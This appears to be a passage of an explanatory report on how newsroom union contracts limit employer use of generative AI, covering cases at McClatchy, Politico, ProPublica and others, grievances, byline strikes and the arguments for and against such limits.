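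Union contracts differ considerably in how strongly they limit replacement by AI. Under The New Republic's contract, AI may not lead to layoffs, fill vacant posts or reduce pay, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Other contracts let the employer eliminate work but require it to offer a transfer with training, or higher severance pay. New York Magazine agreed not to lay anyone off solely because of AI, and to pay four extra weeks' severance to people who lose their jobs partly because of it, according to MediaPost's *'New York Magazine' Signs Contract Deal, Prevents A Walkout*.

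| Clause | Example | What the publisher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and bargaining | Politico must give 60 days' notice of AI tools that change jobs | Introduce the tool after the talks |
| Human review | Ziff Davis must have editors direct and review AI content | Keep only enough editors to review it |
| Control of bylines | Sacramento Bee reporters can withhold their names | Publish the story without the name |
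| Limits on layoffs | New York Magazine may not lay people off solely because of AI | Lay them off for mixed reasons and pay more |
| Ban on replacement | The New Republic may not use AI to fill vacant posts | Drop the work along with the job |

The Ziff Davis contract does not restrict particular uses of AI, as Nieman Lab reported in 2024, so the company could have AI write headlines or draft whole articles. An editor there might keep the job but spend the day reviewing AI output. The New Republic's ban on filling vacancies with AI stops the publisher from waiting for copy editors to leave and then giving their tasks to AI, which a ban on layoffs alone would allow.

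A single word can change how much a contract clause protects. During talks in the Pacific Northwest, the union proposed that no content created by generative AI should appear without human direction and review. McClatchy suggested changing "created" to "substantially created", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). The company could then have argued that the rule did not cover an AI rewrite of a reporter's story, since a person had created most of it.

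A union that thinks the employer has broken the contract files a grievance, a formal complaint. If the two sides can't settle it, an arbitrator, a private judge, makes a binding decision. Arbitrators have rarely had to apply the limits on layoffs. In the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* (April 2026), union representatives in the United States, Greece and the Philippines reported no cases of AI replacing their members.

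Contract limits on AI can also come too late for copy editors. The Texas Tribune laid off its whole copy desk in 2023. Its staff ratified their first contract, which includes limits on AI, in 2026, according to NewsGuild's *AI fight explodes + Guild job opening*.

### The byline strike at McClatchy

McClatchy's unionised journalists bargain in several regional groups, so their rights differ from paper to paper. These differences affected whether reporters could remove their bylines when the company introduced the content scaling agent. On 17 March 2026 Kathy Vetter, its chief of staff for local news, told staff that reporters' work belonged to the company. She said reporters with a contractual right to remove their bylines could do so, but the company would still use their stories. It would keep the other reporters' names, according to TheWrap. Another executive said reporters' names showed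 "authority" to Google.

The Sacramento Bee's union learned on 20 March that the paper was using the tool. It asked for a meeting the same day, because its contract required advance notice. A week later, 31 of its 35 members said they would withhold their bylines from anything the tool produced. In this protest, known as a byline strike, journalists keep working but refuse to have their names published. On 1 April the paper's executive editor agreed not to add reporters' names, TheWrap reported.

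The strike spread to several newsrooms. Julie K. Brown, the Miami Herald reporter known for her investigation of Jeffrey Epstein, was among those who refused to have their names on the articles. In many places, management honoured the refusals and published the articles under editors' names instead, Mills Rodrigo reports. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Idaho Statesman, said colleagues feared that refusing would reduce their page views, which managers track.

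By 30 April, the unions at the Miami Herald, Sacramento Bee, Kansas City Star and Idaho Statesman had also filed grievances, as had the guild for McClatchy's four Washington papers, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). They alleged that McClatchy had broken clauses requiring notice, normally 30 days, of major technological changes. No arbitrator's ruling on these grievances seems to have become public by early December.

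In Washington and Idaho, the dispute over AI became part of year-long contract talks. Staff at five papers struck for one day on 26 May, mainly over pay, AI and pressure to write clickbait, according to OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026). Management made a better offer immediately afterwards, and Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026) reported at the end of June that union members had ratified three-year contracts.

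Under the union contract at the Bellingham Herald, McClatchy cannot use AI to replace staff or cut their pay or hours. The company must tell readers when it has used AI and have a person review anything AI produces, and it cannot discipline journalists for a chatbot's mistakes. Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) gives the fullest list of these terms.

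About ten weeks later, McClatchy laid off Clark and nine other guild members at the Idaho Statesman. He told Columbia Journalism Review that the union would go to arbitration quickly if the company tried to replace them with AI. To win, the union would probably have to show that AI was now doing their work, which is hard if the paper has stopped covering city hall.

In December McClatchy told reporters at the five papers to use the content scaling agent at least once a week or receive verbal warnings (Buchanan, 2026, *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers*). The unions say this breaks their contracts. The contracts' exact wording will matter, and news reports describe it differently. Boise State Public Radio reported that McClatchy can't force reporters to use AI, whereas Salish Current describes a narrower rule, that it can't make them rely on AI as a source of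 fact. The contracts also ban mandatory production quotas in performance reviews, but the company is enforcing its weekly minimum through warnings.

### Politico's two AI tools

Politico's journalists have won the clearest ruling so far. Their 2024 contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially change people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

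Politico launched two AI tools without giving notice. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, produced 500-word reports for paying subscribers, citing the journalists' own articles. No editor checked either product, and both contained factual errors. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and on 26 November 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

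In May 2026, after months of talks about the remedy, Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries, according to the union's announcement, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (NewsGuild, 2026). Politico's managers had told staff that they respected the ruling (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

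Under the ruling, Politico could still launch a similar AI product if it gave notice, bargained and had editors review the output. The arbitrator's remark about quality concerns tools from 2024, and a better model might change that judgment, though not the duty to give notice. The case did not test whether a contract can save jobs, because Politico had not laid anyone off over AI.

### ProPublica and the trouble with long promises

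Staff at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, went on strike for 24 hours on 8 April 2026, after more than two years of talks on a first contract. They wanted a ban on layoffs due to AI and the right to refuse a tool they believed in good faith would introduce errors. Poynter (2026) reported that they had also filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, because management had published an AI policy without bargaining over it.

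Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that it was "too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". He did not want to make guarantees in a multiyear contract. The New York Times has its own rule that people must guide and review any use of generative AI in the newsroom, but managers gave a similar reason for keeping it out of the union contract.

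The managers have a point, because models improved greatly on GDPval within seven months and a contract can last four years. But an employer can change its own policy at any time. In April, McClatchy removed its public AI guidelines from the Miami Herald's website. Notice clauses handle rapid changes in AI better than lists of forbidden uses, because they also cover tools that neither side foresaw when they signed.

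ProPublica's staff later ratified a four-year contract that requires management to keep an AI policy that includes human involvement and gives staff seats on an AI committee. Laid-off staff have priority for job openings for 14 months. The highlights in NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition* do not include a ban on layoffs due to AI.

### Do employers have to give notice of AI layoffs?

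American federal law does not require employers to disclose that AI is the reason for layoffs. The WARN Act of 1988 requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, whatever the cause, but generally only if at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. The Miami Herald's layoffs of 20 unionised journalists and five managers, about a quarter of its newsroom, reached only half that threshold.

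New York State has gone a little further. Since March 2025 it has asked employers, on its own layoff notice form, whether automation, including AI, is a reason for the layoffs. In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a federal bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Axios found in July 2026 that Congress had made little progress on AI at work. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, was backing bills on matters like automated management and surveillance, such as the No Robot Bosses Act, rather than on notice of layoffs.

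French employers who dismiss workers for economic reasons must state the reason in the dismissal letter. These letters are better evidence of AI's role than American notices, although employers can still choose the reason that is easiest to defend.

### Quality, workload and a say for staff

The best argument for limits is that publishers have put out bad AI text when nobody could stop them. At Politico, a neutral arbitrator found errors that no editor had corrected. At the Idaho Statesman, an AI-compiled list wrongly reported that a Boise brewery was closing. The brewery told The Stranger that its monthly sales had since been 20% to 50% lower, though some of that fall may have other causes. The paper's own reporting was accurate, so a rule requiring someone to check such lists against it would probably have prevented the mistake.

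Consultation can also force managers to work out what they are planning. Infopro Digital had not measured its copy editors' workload until staff, experts and a judge demanded it. Michael Lycklama, who chairs the Statesman's union, told TheWrap that managers at McClatchy couldn't say how they knew their AI tools were working. Gina Chua, who runs a journalism centre at the City University of New York, said new processes tend to go better when employees support them than when managers impose them.

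Nobody seems to have compared error rates or workloads in newsrooms with and without these clauses, so the evidence consists of individual cases, many of them publicised by unions.

### Publishers short of money, and outlets without unions

The main argument against limits is that they delay savings that a publisher losing money needs now. McClatchy executives told staff in November that local journalism was no longer a viable business model, Keierleber reported. If they are right, money spent on tasks that software could do would be better spent on reporters.

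The cost of a delay depends on the publisher. If each of Gisi's eight copy editors costs €60,000 a year and the court case delays their dismissal by six months, the delay costs €240,000, or about 0.6% of what the two Infopro Digital subsidiaries earned in 2024. A newspaper close to bankruptcy might have to cut a reporter to pay for the same delay. At McClatchy and Politico, however, the slow process hurt the staff more than the publisher. The contracts in Washington and Idaho did not stop McClatchy from cutting jobs quickly, and Politico took 21 months from the first grievance to agree to close its report builder.

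Limits on AI in some workplaces can also lead employers to use it where no such limits apply. McClatchy tested its AI tool early at the Centre Daily Times, which had no union, and in February it began putting reporters' real names on the tool's articles there, according to NewsGuild. The move backfired when every journalist at the paper signed a union card that spring, and by August they had an agreement that let them withhold their bylines.

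Employers have other ways to move work out of a union's reach. The union contract at the Associated Press bars the company from using AI to displace union members, according to the Reuters Institute, but the AP moved video producer jobs to India instead. Book publishers can send copy editing to freelancers, who have no right under American labour law to bargain collectively. Hundreds of employees at the publisher Hachette began a union campaign in April 2026 and are asking for protection from AI, but a contract there would cover only staff.

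Some new competitors have hardly any staff to protect. Daily News's 11 automated town papers have no local editor who could file a grievance, so a unionised newspaper competing with them would be the only one paying for human review.
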